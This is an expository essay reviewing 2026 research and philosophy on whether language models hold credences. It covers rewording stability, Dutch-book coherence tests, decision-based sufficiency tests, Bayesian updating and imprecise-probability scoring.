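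Evidence from 2026 suggests that the strongest models' stated probabilities come close to guiding their actions as beliefs would. The probabilities also respond well to evidence when the models can reason at length and, for harder problems, run code. They are not coherent across related questions asked in separate conversations, and results are mixed on whether they stay the same when a question is reworded.

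### Stability under rewording

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models pairs of equivalent questions about future events, each question in a separate chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 3% when asked whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but 10% when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". The same rewording lowered Gemma 4 31B's probability from 20% to 10%.

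Not every pair was equivalent. In one pair, one question asked whether courts would "block" new restrictions on postal ballots and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down. The researchers also counted any difference, however small, as a failure, and took one random sample of each answer. Two samples from the same wording can also differ, so their test can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

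In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, then asked again with a prompt saying that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the new prompt changed the stated probability about as much as repeating the original prompt did. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, it changed the probability substantially more. The stronger models therefore passed, but the test was mild because the medical question stayed the same. Larger changes to the protocol can shift stated confidence much more, as the comparison of elicitation methods showed.

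### How a Dutch book works

Bets offer a way to measure coherence. If a ticket pays $1 when a certain team wins the cup and nothing otherwise, someone with credence 0.6 that the team will win should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, her fair price.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 that a team will win and 0.5 that it will not. If the model buys a $1 bet on each outcome at those prices, it pays $1.10. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the model loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.9, the model would have lost the same amount by selling both bets. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them.

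The bets are imaginary, but they are useful for testing because a researcher can find a contradiction from the stated probabilities alone, without knowing who won the cup. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

### Fourteen questions about one share price

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied de Finetti's theorem to 15 models. Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a share's returns over the previous 60 trading days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". They asked about each event in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share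 and date.

For each set of 14 answers, a program searched for the best Dutch book. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let eᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. The bettor's profit is the sum of

bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

over all the events. The program chose the stakes, up to a total size of 1, that made the profit as large as possible in the worst case.

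In the cup example, betting half a unit against each of the two figures guarantees a profit of 0.05. Lowering each figure by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, would make them coherent. The guaranteed profit always equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the whole set of probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one of the two middle ranges, 0.3833 to a return in the other, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor who puts a third of a unit on each of the two separate ranges and a third against the combined range is sure to make 0.011 units.

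OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, 0.002, so adjustments of about 0.2 percentage points would have made its stated probabilities coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, which corresponds to adjustments of about 20 percentage points. Fourteen models did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

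An average of 0.2 points is small, but rounding doesn't fully explain it. GPT-OSS-120B reported its figures to four decimal places, so rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit was at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases.

### Random slips or steady contradictions

If a model held coherent credences but reported them with small random errors, averaging several answers to each question would remove most of the contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by asking GPT-OSS-120B every question five times. Averaging helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical across all five passes. The model's answers to related questions contradicted one another even though they rarely changed between passes.

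Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes raised the guaranteed profit significantly. Two raised it the most, to at least several times the original level. In one, the person expressed optimism, and in the other, they admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. A listener might reasonably treat optimism about a share as weak evidence and move all 14 probabilities together and coherently. But that evidence would not justify moving both an event and its opposite towards 70%, which is one way a note could raise the profit.

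Useful information did not always make the stated probabilities more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it was given a count of past returns in each range, but much less coherent when it was told to do the counting itself, perhaps because it recounted in every session and sometimes got different results. Naming the company and quoting a headline about it also increased the contradictions.

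These experiments on repetition and wording tested only one model on one kind of forecast. They do show that a model can give nearly the same probability each time a prompt is repeated, even when its probabilities for related questions are inconsistent with each other. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for asking related questions.

### Separate and joint questioning

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one prompt, the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the profit, while pairing events with little logical connection increased it. The model therefore became more coherent when the prompt contained logically related events, not simply because it contained a second question.

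Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast in questions about politics, business and technology. They tested three rules on ten scenarios each: equivalent questions should get equal probabilities, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and a stricter condition should never be more probable than a looser one. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

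When the researchers asked the related questions in separate chats, nearly every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Asking the questions one after another in the same chat reduced violations to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Both sets of rates include violations of any size, many of them far smaller than the 23 points in the Taiwan example.

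Coherence within one chat is weak evidence that a model holds a credence. Strong models can evidently apply the basic rules of probability, so a model that has just written "35%" can subtract it from 100 to get the probability that the event won't happen, without having any opinion about Taiwan. Filbry and colleagues attribute the contradictions between chats to the lack of a persistent representation that they share. But a shared estimate would produce much the same contradictions if the model reported it differently depending on the wording.

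### When the action gives away more than the report

A credence that guides action should also reflect everything the decision-maker knows about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues test for this and call the test sufficiency. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. In separate chats, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If it chose arbitrarily, with no information beyond the 30%, illness should be about equally common in both groups, with 12 cases among the 40 and 18 among the 60. If instead 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, the model's diagnoses drew on information that its stated probability left out.

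Given the stated probability p, the action a should be independent of the outcome θ. Researchers can test this without knowing how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis. That weight affects how often the model diagnoses disease when it states a 30% probability, but it can't help the model pick out which of those patients are ill.

A program that states random probabilities and takes random actions would satisfy independence, so Yamin and colleagues add a second condition. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile when the patient is ill. They prove that a model satisfies both conditions exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities.

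They tried the test on four medical tasks with 200 cases each, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed strict independence, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix this. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, they predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability together with the action. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error. A negative number means the predictions got worse.

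| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Infant fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages and for three of the tasks, but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek R1's actions carried more extra information than Llama's. Part of the discrepancy could come from rounding. A model with a credence of 26% for some patients and 34% for others might report 30% for all of them, then diagnose the disease more often in the second group. It would fail the test even though its credences guided every decision.

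The models did better on the condition on rising probabilities. Actions clearly shifted in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on infant fever clearly violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the stated belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

### One number behind sixteen answers

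*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some models act on something like a credence. It starts from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

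The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. Three asked for the probability of the event, as a number, as a range or in words. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest presented the same four decision problems in three ways. For instance, the model might be told that it should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or that a bet on disease wins 4 points if right and loses 1 if wrong. An agent that cares only about expected value should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three versions.

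Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no prompt, they modelled the probability q of a yes by

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)),

where α and β are constants fitted to that prompt and β is positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. The average stated probability had to equal z, which put z on the scale of a probability. After fitting the constants on one set of cases, they took new cases, estimated z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

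For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when the researchers fitted the constants on two subjects and tested them on the third. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

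A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance. For example, if predictions from all the answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly and predictions from the stated probability ranked 87%, with chance at 50%, the share would be 37/40, or about 93%. The share was considerably lower for weak models.

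Strong models also came close to applying the rule in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes near the stated threshold in all three versions of the problem. Its decisions concerned outside events, whereas the models that ignored thresholds for abstaining had to judge their own answers. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched at different points in different versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

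These results are compatible with the contradictions Dutch books expose. Smolin and Wilder asked many questions about one proposition per case, while Andrews and Sarkar asked about many related propositions. A model can answer and act consistently on whether a patient has kidney disease even if its probabilities for related claims don't add up. Yamin and colleagues observed this directly when they checked whether a model's overall probability for a disease matched the weighted average of its probabilities for different patient groups. The errors were usually large, and models that did well on actions did not necessarily do well on this test.

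There is also a simpler explanation for the agreement among the 16 answers. Every prompt gave the model the same facts about the patient and told it to reason before answering. A model that could reliably work out a patient's risk would reach a similar figure each time, even if it had no opinion about the patient beforehand. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Wilder also co-wrote the sufficiency test, so much of this evidence about action comes from overlapping teams.

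### Training small models to act on their figures

Small models are much further from acting on the probabilities they state. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 datasets in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a student has passed none of his courses, and the model must decide whether to offer him support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. Offering support has the lower expected penalty if the probability of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

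The models stated a probability and chose an action in the same reply. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated. Mentioning costs in the prompt also changed their probabilities by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain, although the costs are not evidence about whether the student will drop out. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the larger models, but it did not reliably prevent the shift in probabilities.

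The researchers then trained the models on worked examples. Each example repeated the probability the model had given before it saw any costs, then gave the action that this probability and the costs implied. The examples did not include who had actually dropped out, so they taught the model to be consistent with its own estimates. Contradictory decisions became less common in all six models, and the shift in stated probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

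The improvements carried over unevenly. Models trained to give short answers applied the costs almost as well in unfamiliar subjects, but when the costs came in a form unlike any in training, 16% to 43% of their decisions still contradicted their stated probabilities. The shift in stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern, hardly changing with new descriptions of the costs but growing two to three times as large in new subjects. A model that had learned one general procedure, to keep its estimate and compare it with the threshold, should have handled both kinds of change, so the result looks more like two partly separate habits.

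Training also made the models better at detecting when a decision had no answer. Before training, models that replied directly identified whether a cost was missing from the prompt, and which one, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training on short answers raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the others.

### Response to evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the new credence in each hypothesis should be proportional to the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule, using invented proteins that no model could have read about. The prompt listed the types of protein, the starting probability of each, and the laboratory test results each tends to produce.

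In one example, four types were equally likely until a test result ruled out two of them. The result was about 29 times as probable for "Xylocorein" as for "Nebulase", so their probabilities should have become 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the two types correctly but adjusted their probabilities much too little. With reasoning, it got both figures exactly right.

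A model could not solve a harder version by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that the problem needed a simulation with random numbers, but it had no means of running one. It made up the results and gave 85% to a type whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers let it write and run code, it gave that type 27% and came within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct answer for all four types.

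These tests measure whether a model can update probabilities when the prompt supplies every number. The game of Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal, comes closer to testing the model's own opinions. Filbry and colleagues asked models how likely the answer to each question was to be yes for each animal, then used those replies to calculate how probable each animal should be after a series of answers. Without reasoning, the models' direct judgements soon departed from the calculated probabilities. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

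The format of the answer can make an otherwise good update less accurate. In one of Jhang's experiments, models gave five candidate estimates instead of one. Asking them to weight each candidate increased their average distance from the correct Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points, whereas a short step-by-step calculation brought the error close to its minimum.

A model's stated probability can also change without new evidence. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. People also change their minds by thinking, so this alone does not count against belief. But the model settled on different probabilities from the same facts about the patient, depending on which reasoning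 it happened to sample. The stated probability generally predicted the model's decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different ones.

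## Does a model have one credence per proposition?

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities of 3% and 10% for the same death toll in a conflict between India and Pakistan, depending on whether the question said "at least 1,000" or "four figures". We would need to know Gemini's credence to say which answer was honest, and the two answers don't settle whether it has a single credence for this proposition.

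### Where scoring theory needs a credence

The proof that the Brier score is proper uses the forecaster's credence p both as one of the numbers she could report and to set the weights in her expected penalty, which is (x − p)² + p(1 − p) if she reports x. If Gemini's credence was 3%, reporting 10% raised its expected penalty by 0.0049, and if its credence was 10%, reporting 3% raised it by the same amount. Without a credence there is no expected penalty to minimise, so if Gemini had none, neither report was better in expectation or more honest than the other.

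Threshold compliance depends on the same assumption, because it compares the threshold with the model's own probability of being correct.

Measuring the average accuracy of the reports doesn't require that assumption. The penalty (x − y)² uses only the stated figure and the outcome, so if the death toll stays below 1,000, the two penalties will be 0.0009 and 0.01 whatever Gemini believes. Calibration, resolution and AUROC are also well defined without the assumption. Part of propriety also holds, because if the same figure must be given for a whole group of answers, the share of right answers gets the lowest average Brier penalty. That explains why training on the Brier penalty moves a model's percentages towards observed frequencies, but it doesn't show that the model has become more candid about a belief.

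### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street make three separate claims about what researchers mean by a model's credence, whether such credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them.

They claim that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models. Researchers cannot just mean next-token probabilities, since they attribute confidence about facts such as who directed a film. Many also say they want models to be honest about their internal states, which makes sense only if there is a state to be honest about. This suggests they mean more than that a protocol can elicit useful numbers. The argument is good evidence that researchers intend to describe a real state of the model, but it gives no evidence that they succeed.

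Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They define a credence as a state that helps cause behaviour, as it does in people, even if a computer realises it differently from a brain. If a model moves through a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right" and then describes the layout correctly, degrees of confidence about the building might explain its success, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's hidden states whether a sentence is true, but they could also do this if the hidden states encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. The hidden states might also mark sentences only as true or false, with no degrees in between. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their own confidence, because models are trained to mimic human language.

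Keeling and Street's third claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may not track them. A stated percentage is only one of several the model could have produced. Many samples are better evidence. If most of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is a reasonable guess. But the user's settings affect the spread. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen p, so a p near 0 makes almost all the replies agree. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and setting p to 1. That removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the spread reflects a credence.

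Deriving a credence from token probabilities requires what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, a rule that turns probabilities of words into a credence in a proposition. Suppose a model has been asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, another word of agreement with probability 0.20, "No" or an equivalent with probability 0.10, "Probably" with probability 0.12, and something irrelevant with probability 0.08. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50. Adding its synonyms gives 0.70. Dividing that by the total for agreement and denial gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "Probably", which expresses a legitimate attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 70% chance of saying yes. The probabilities can also change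 when the question is reworded.

Later experiments supply some of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing in 2024. When Kumaran changed the hidden states of Gemma 4 along a direction tied to stated confidence, the model changed how often it withheld answers. This links stated confidence to a cause of the model's behaviour, though that cause may be readiness to commit to an answer rather than a degree of belief that the answer is true.

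### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of measuring a person's credences don't carry over to models. An experimenter can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, or pay her according to her Brier score. But a language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

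In a test by Yamin and colleagues, the prompt announced that squared error would determine the score, but GPT-5's figures hardly changed. They may already have been its best estimates, or the announcement may have given it no incentive. Reinforcement learning does attach consequences to a score, but it works by altering the network, so the new figures come from a changed model rather than from the original model responding to an incentive.

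Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the network, where researchers can read and edit every hidden state. They propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the figures decoded from the representation do well under a strictly proper score on questions the model ought to be able to answer, which include settled facts but not free will or the economy in 2050. Coherence means that the figures roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and stay the same when "the cup is to the right of the dog" is rephrased as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. A researcher could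 test this by pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

No single condition is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes did well on simple statements. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had presumably detected something that correlated with truth in the original data. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in the hidden states that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

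The probabilities that strong models state guide their decisions fairly well but are not coherent across separate chats. That doesn't settle whether the models meet the four conditions, which apply to an internal representation. A model could have a coherent representation and still give incoherent reports if wording affected how it turned the representation into a report. So far nobody has found a representation that clearly meets all four conditions.

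### Representation without settled action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of belief into whether a model represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They argue that models have representations according to the main philosophical theories. The models' hidden states carry information about the world and affect what the models write, and training selected those states because they worked. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules or shown a board. Probes could read the state of each square from its hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers flipped a square in those hidden states, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered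 board.

Sceptics object that a model trained to predict words does nothing else. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing physics is a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook. They answer the objection that models only memorise by pointing out that Othello-GPT played equally well in games whose opening move was missing from its training data.

On most theories, a model has beliefs and desires only if its outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. Goldstein and Levinstein find that models' behaviour in games suggests that they pursue goals but doesn't establish it. The main reason for doubt, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, is that models' outputs vary from prompt to prompt.

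The Othello case also counts against the idea that a model has one credence per proposition. According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following one consistent procedure. If so, a model can carry accurate information about each square without a consistent picture of the whole board. A language model could likewise carry accurate information about many propositions without having one credence for each.

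Other philosophers are more willing to attribute beliefs to models, or less concerned with settling whether models have them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models plainly answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs in some ways but not others. Following his approach, we might ask what sort of state, if any, could produce both 3% and 10%.

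### Five readings of the conflict

Conflicts like Gemini's are common. According to *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), several recent studies together suggest that elicited probabilities can vary substantially with the prompt. There are at least five ways to understand this variation, and they make different predictions.

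| Reading | Same wording repeated | Question reworded | Related claims in separate chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence, reported with noise | Figures scatter around the credence | Same average | Averages obey the laws of probability |
| One credence per context | Figures agree | Figures may differ | Contradictions can persist |
| Best fit to all behaviour | Most figures near the fitted value | Mostly small differences | Figures roughly coherent |
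| Imprecise set | Figures within a range | Same range | Contradictions, but only within the ranges |
| No credence | Whatever the procedure produces | Whatever the procedure produces | Whatever the procedure produces |

Noise is the most familiar explanation. Suppose each report equals the credence plus a random error that averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to the outcome. The expected Brier penalty is then the penalty for the credence plus s², so a score would measure both the quality of the credence and the reliability of the reporting. Averaging k independent reports would reduce the noise term to s²/k. If Gemini's credence was 6.5% and each report missed it by 3.5 points, noise added only about 0.0012 to the penalty.

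But random noise should differ between repetitions, and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer when asked one of Andrews and Sarkar's questions again, even though its answers to different questions contradicted each other. A defender of the single-credence view could say that each wording adds its own fixed error. Researchers could test this by averaging over many wordings rather than repetitions, which should make the contradictions disappear if the defender is right.

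Perhaps the model has a different credence in each context. A network trained on the work of many writers might give a cautious analyst's estimate under one prompt and an alarmist's under another. This would fit the drop in contradictions when Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in one chat, though simple subtraction would also explain it. A credence that varies by context also raises the question of whether it belongs to the trained network, the commercial product, one conversation or a character that the model plays in it. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature assumes an answer to what counts as one language model without a framework for counting them.

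However, the wording "reach four figures" adds no evidence and doesn't suggest a different speaker. If every rewording creates a new believer, each credence lasts for a single reply and guides nothing else, so it is hard to distinguish from a number produced on request. A score then measures the credences in whatever contexts the test happens to create, and a good result under one prompt is little evidence of how the model will do under another.

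A third approach is to find the credence that best fits everything the model does. Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage developed such theories for people, defining a person's credences as the probabilities that, along with her values, make sense of her choices. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder fitted one hidden number to all of a model's answers about a case. That number predicted new answers well, so this reading is the best supported of the five for strong models judging a single claim from facts in the prompt.

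Fitting a credence to behaviour works less well when the behaviour is inconsistent, because the best fit then depends on how one measures fit. Gemini's two figures average 6.5% if one averages the probabilities and 5.5% if one averages their log-odds. The theorems behind the approach also require consistent preferences, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Keeling and Street object that a credence constructed from behaviour cannot explain what goes on inside the model. A Brier score for the 3% would measure only one piece of behaviour, so to score the credence, a researcher would have to fit it first and then compare it with the outcome. The fitted value would at least give "honest" a meaning again, because a report could be close to that value or far from it.

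The model might instead have an imprecise opinion, represented by a set of probabilities rather than a single one. If the set runs from 3% to 10%, each reply could give a different probability from it. This would also explain contradictions between related claims. Gemini's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan and for no blockade, which added up to more than 100%, could come from different members of the set, even if each member obeys the laws of probability. But a wide enough set can accommodate any two figures, so this explanation is of little use without independent evidence of the set's limits. A score for one stated figure would also reflect both the set and which member the reply happened to use.

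Finally, a model may have no credence at all, only a procedure that turns prompts into numbers. That would help explain why a remark about a phone battery at 70% can make its forecasts less coherent. The main evidence against this view is that stated confidence predicts later decisions. A sceptic can reply that similar prompts set off similar calculations. This reply works against the evidence from Smolin and Wilder, but less well against Kumaran, who used hidden states recorded before any prompt mentioned withholding to predict what a model would withhold. If the sceptic is right, a score measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the prompt and the sampling, much as one might score a formula for predicting rain. The score is still just as useful to someone who always follows the same procedure.

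### Asking for a range

If a model's opinion is imprecise, we can prompt it for a lower and an upper probability, which imprecise probability theory assigns to each claim. One reason to use two probabilities is to separate ignorance from indifference. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both say that heads has a 50% chance, but only the first has much evidence for it.

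*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quiz question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England and Wales as separate options even though they hosted it together. A model might give each 50% because both are right or because it has no information about the host. The paper calls uncertainty that comes from the question first-order, and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves second-order.

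They measure the two with different prompts. For first-order uncertainty, the model sets a price for a bet on each answer, where a winning bet pays $1 and the prices must add up to $1. The more evenly the prices spread, the more ambiguous the question. For second-order uncertainty, the model gives the smallest probability it finds plausible for each answer and the largest it finds defensible. A program checks that the lower probabilities add up to no more than 1, and asks again if they don't. The score is

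1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

Lower probabilities of 0.45 for England and 0.45 for Wales leave 0.10 unassigned, which suggests that the model has detected that the question is ambiguous. If both were 0.10 instead, the unassigned 0.80 would suggest ignorance.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the prompts separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule for scrambling words from examples. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then rotated the letters by one position. The researchers also switched some output letters to lower case at random, which the model could not learn to predict from any number of examples. With 80 examples, more random switching raised the first-order score and left the range-based score almost flat. With a fixed amount of switching, more examples lowered the range-based score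 roughly in line with the model's errors, while the model's ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high.

The gains were smaller on real questions. Yang and colleagues used the width of the ranges to tell right answers from wrong ones in samples of 200 unambiguous questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MMLU-Pro exam, the AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary stated percentage. For GPT-5, it was 0.862 compared with 0.859. On one of the other two tests, the ordinary percentage did slightly better.

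The models' answers agreed most often with the maximin rule, which picks the answer whose probability range has the highest lower bound. They agreed less often with the rule that picks the highest upper bound and with two rules based on exact probabilities. The comparison with exact probabilities is less clean because those came from other prompts.

These results show that a range can carry information that a single figure leaves out, but not that the model held a range before the prompt asked for one. The limits are stated figures too, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify their assumption that such figures are approximately rational. It would help to know whether the limits stay at 3% and 10% when the question is reworded.

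In another method, Yang and colleagues build the range from disagreement, taking the lowest and highest figures from several models or from five runs of the same model. If the variation between runs is noise, the five figures are imperfect reports of one credence and should be averaged. Yang and colleagues instead treat them as distinct beliefs. We can't tell from the five figures alone which treatment is right.

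### Why ranges are hard to score

Under a proper score for ranges, a forecaster whose opinion is a range of probabilities would do best by reporting exactly that range. Suppose single-probability reports get the usual Brier penalty, and a forecaster's range for a claim is 30% to 70%. The score's designer must decide what penalty to give that range.

If the penalty for reporting a range is 0.30 whether the claim is true or false, she would do better to say 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25 in either case. If it is 0.20, someone whose exact credence is 50% would do better to report a range she doesn't have. At 0.25, the two reports always receive the same penalty, so the score gives her no reason to prefer the truthful one. Different penalties for the true and false cases lead to the same three problems.

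*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) extends the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities and proves the general result that no real-valued score for such forecasts is strictly proper. It also has a more positive result for forecasters who follow one of two decision rules. One of these, Γ-maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result across the forecaster's set of probabilities.

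Under the same rule, a forecaster whose set runs from 3% to 10% should say 10% when a benchmark accepts only one number. Her worst expected Brier penalty is 0.0900 if she says 10%, compared with 0.0912 for 6.5% and 0.0949 for 3%. She should give the same answer under every wording, so the score would never reveal that her opinion was imprecise. Gemini's 3% doesn't fit this pattern, so if Gemini has an imprecise opinion, it isn't choosing its reports this way.

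The result is awkward for the view that accuracy is the source of epistemic value. Joyce held both that accuracy makes credences rational and that a set of probabilities represents belief better than a single one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) responds to the lack of suitable scores by trying to design new ones. In the meantime, researchers can test whether wide ranges correlate with wrong answers, as Yang and colleagues did, but that test doesn't reward a model for stating the right limits.

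### Are people any different?

Asking people for their credences may also partly create them. In 1926, Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief by bets, but he noticed that offering someone a bet might change her opinion, much as placing a charge in an electric field alters the field being measured. In 1971, Savage worked out how scoring rules elicit the probabilities of an ideally consistent person, but real people are not ideally consistent.

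In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler went further with support theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People typically give a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from natural causes, though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Spelling out the possibilities brings more of them to mind. Gemini's 3% and 10% look like the same kind of effect.

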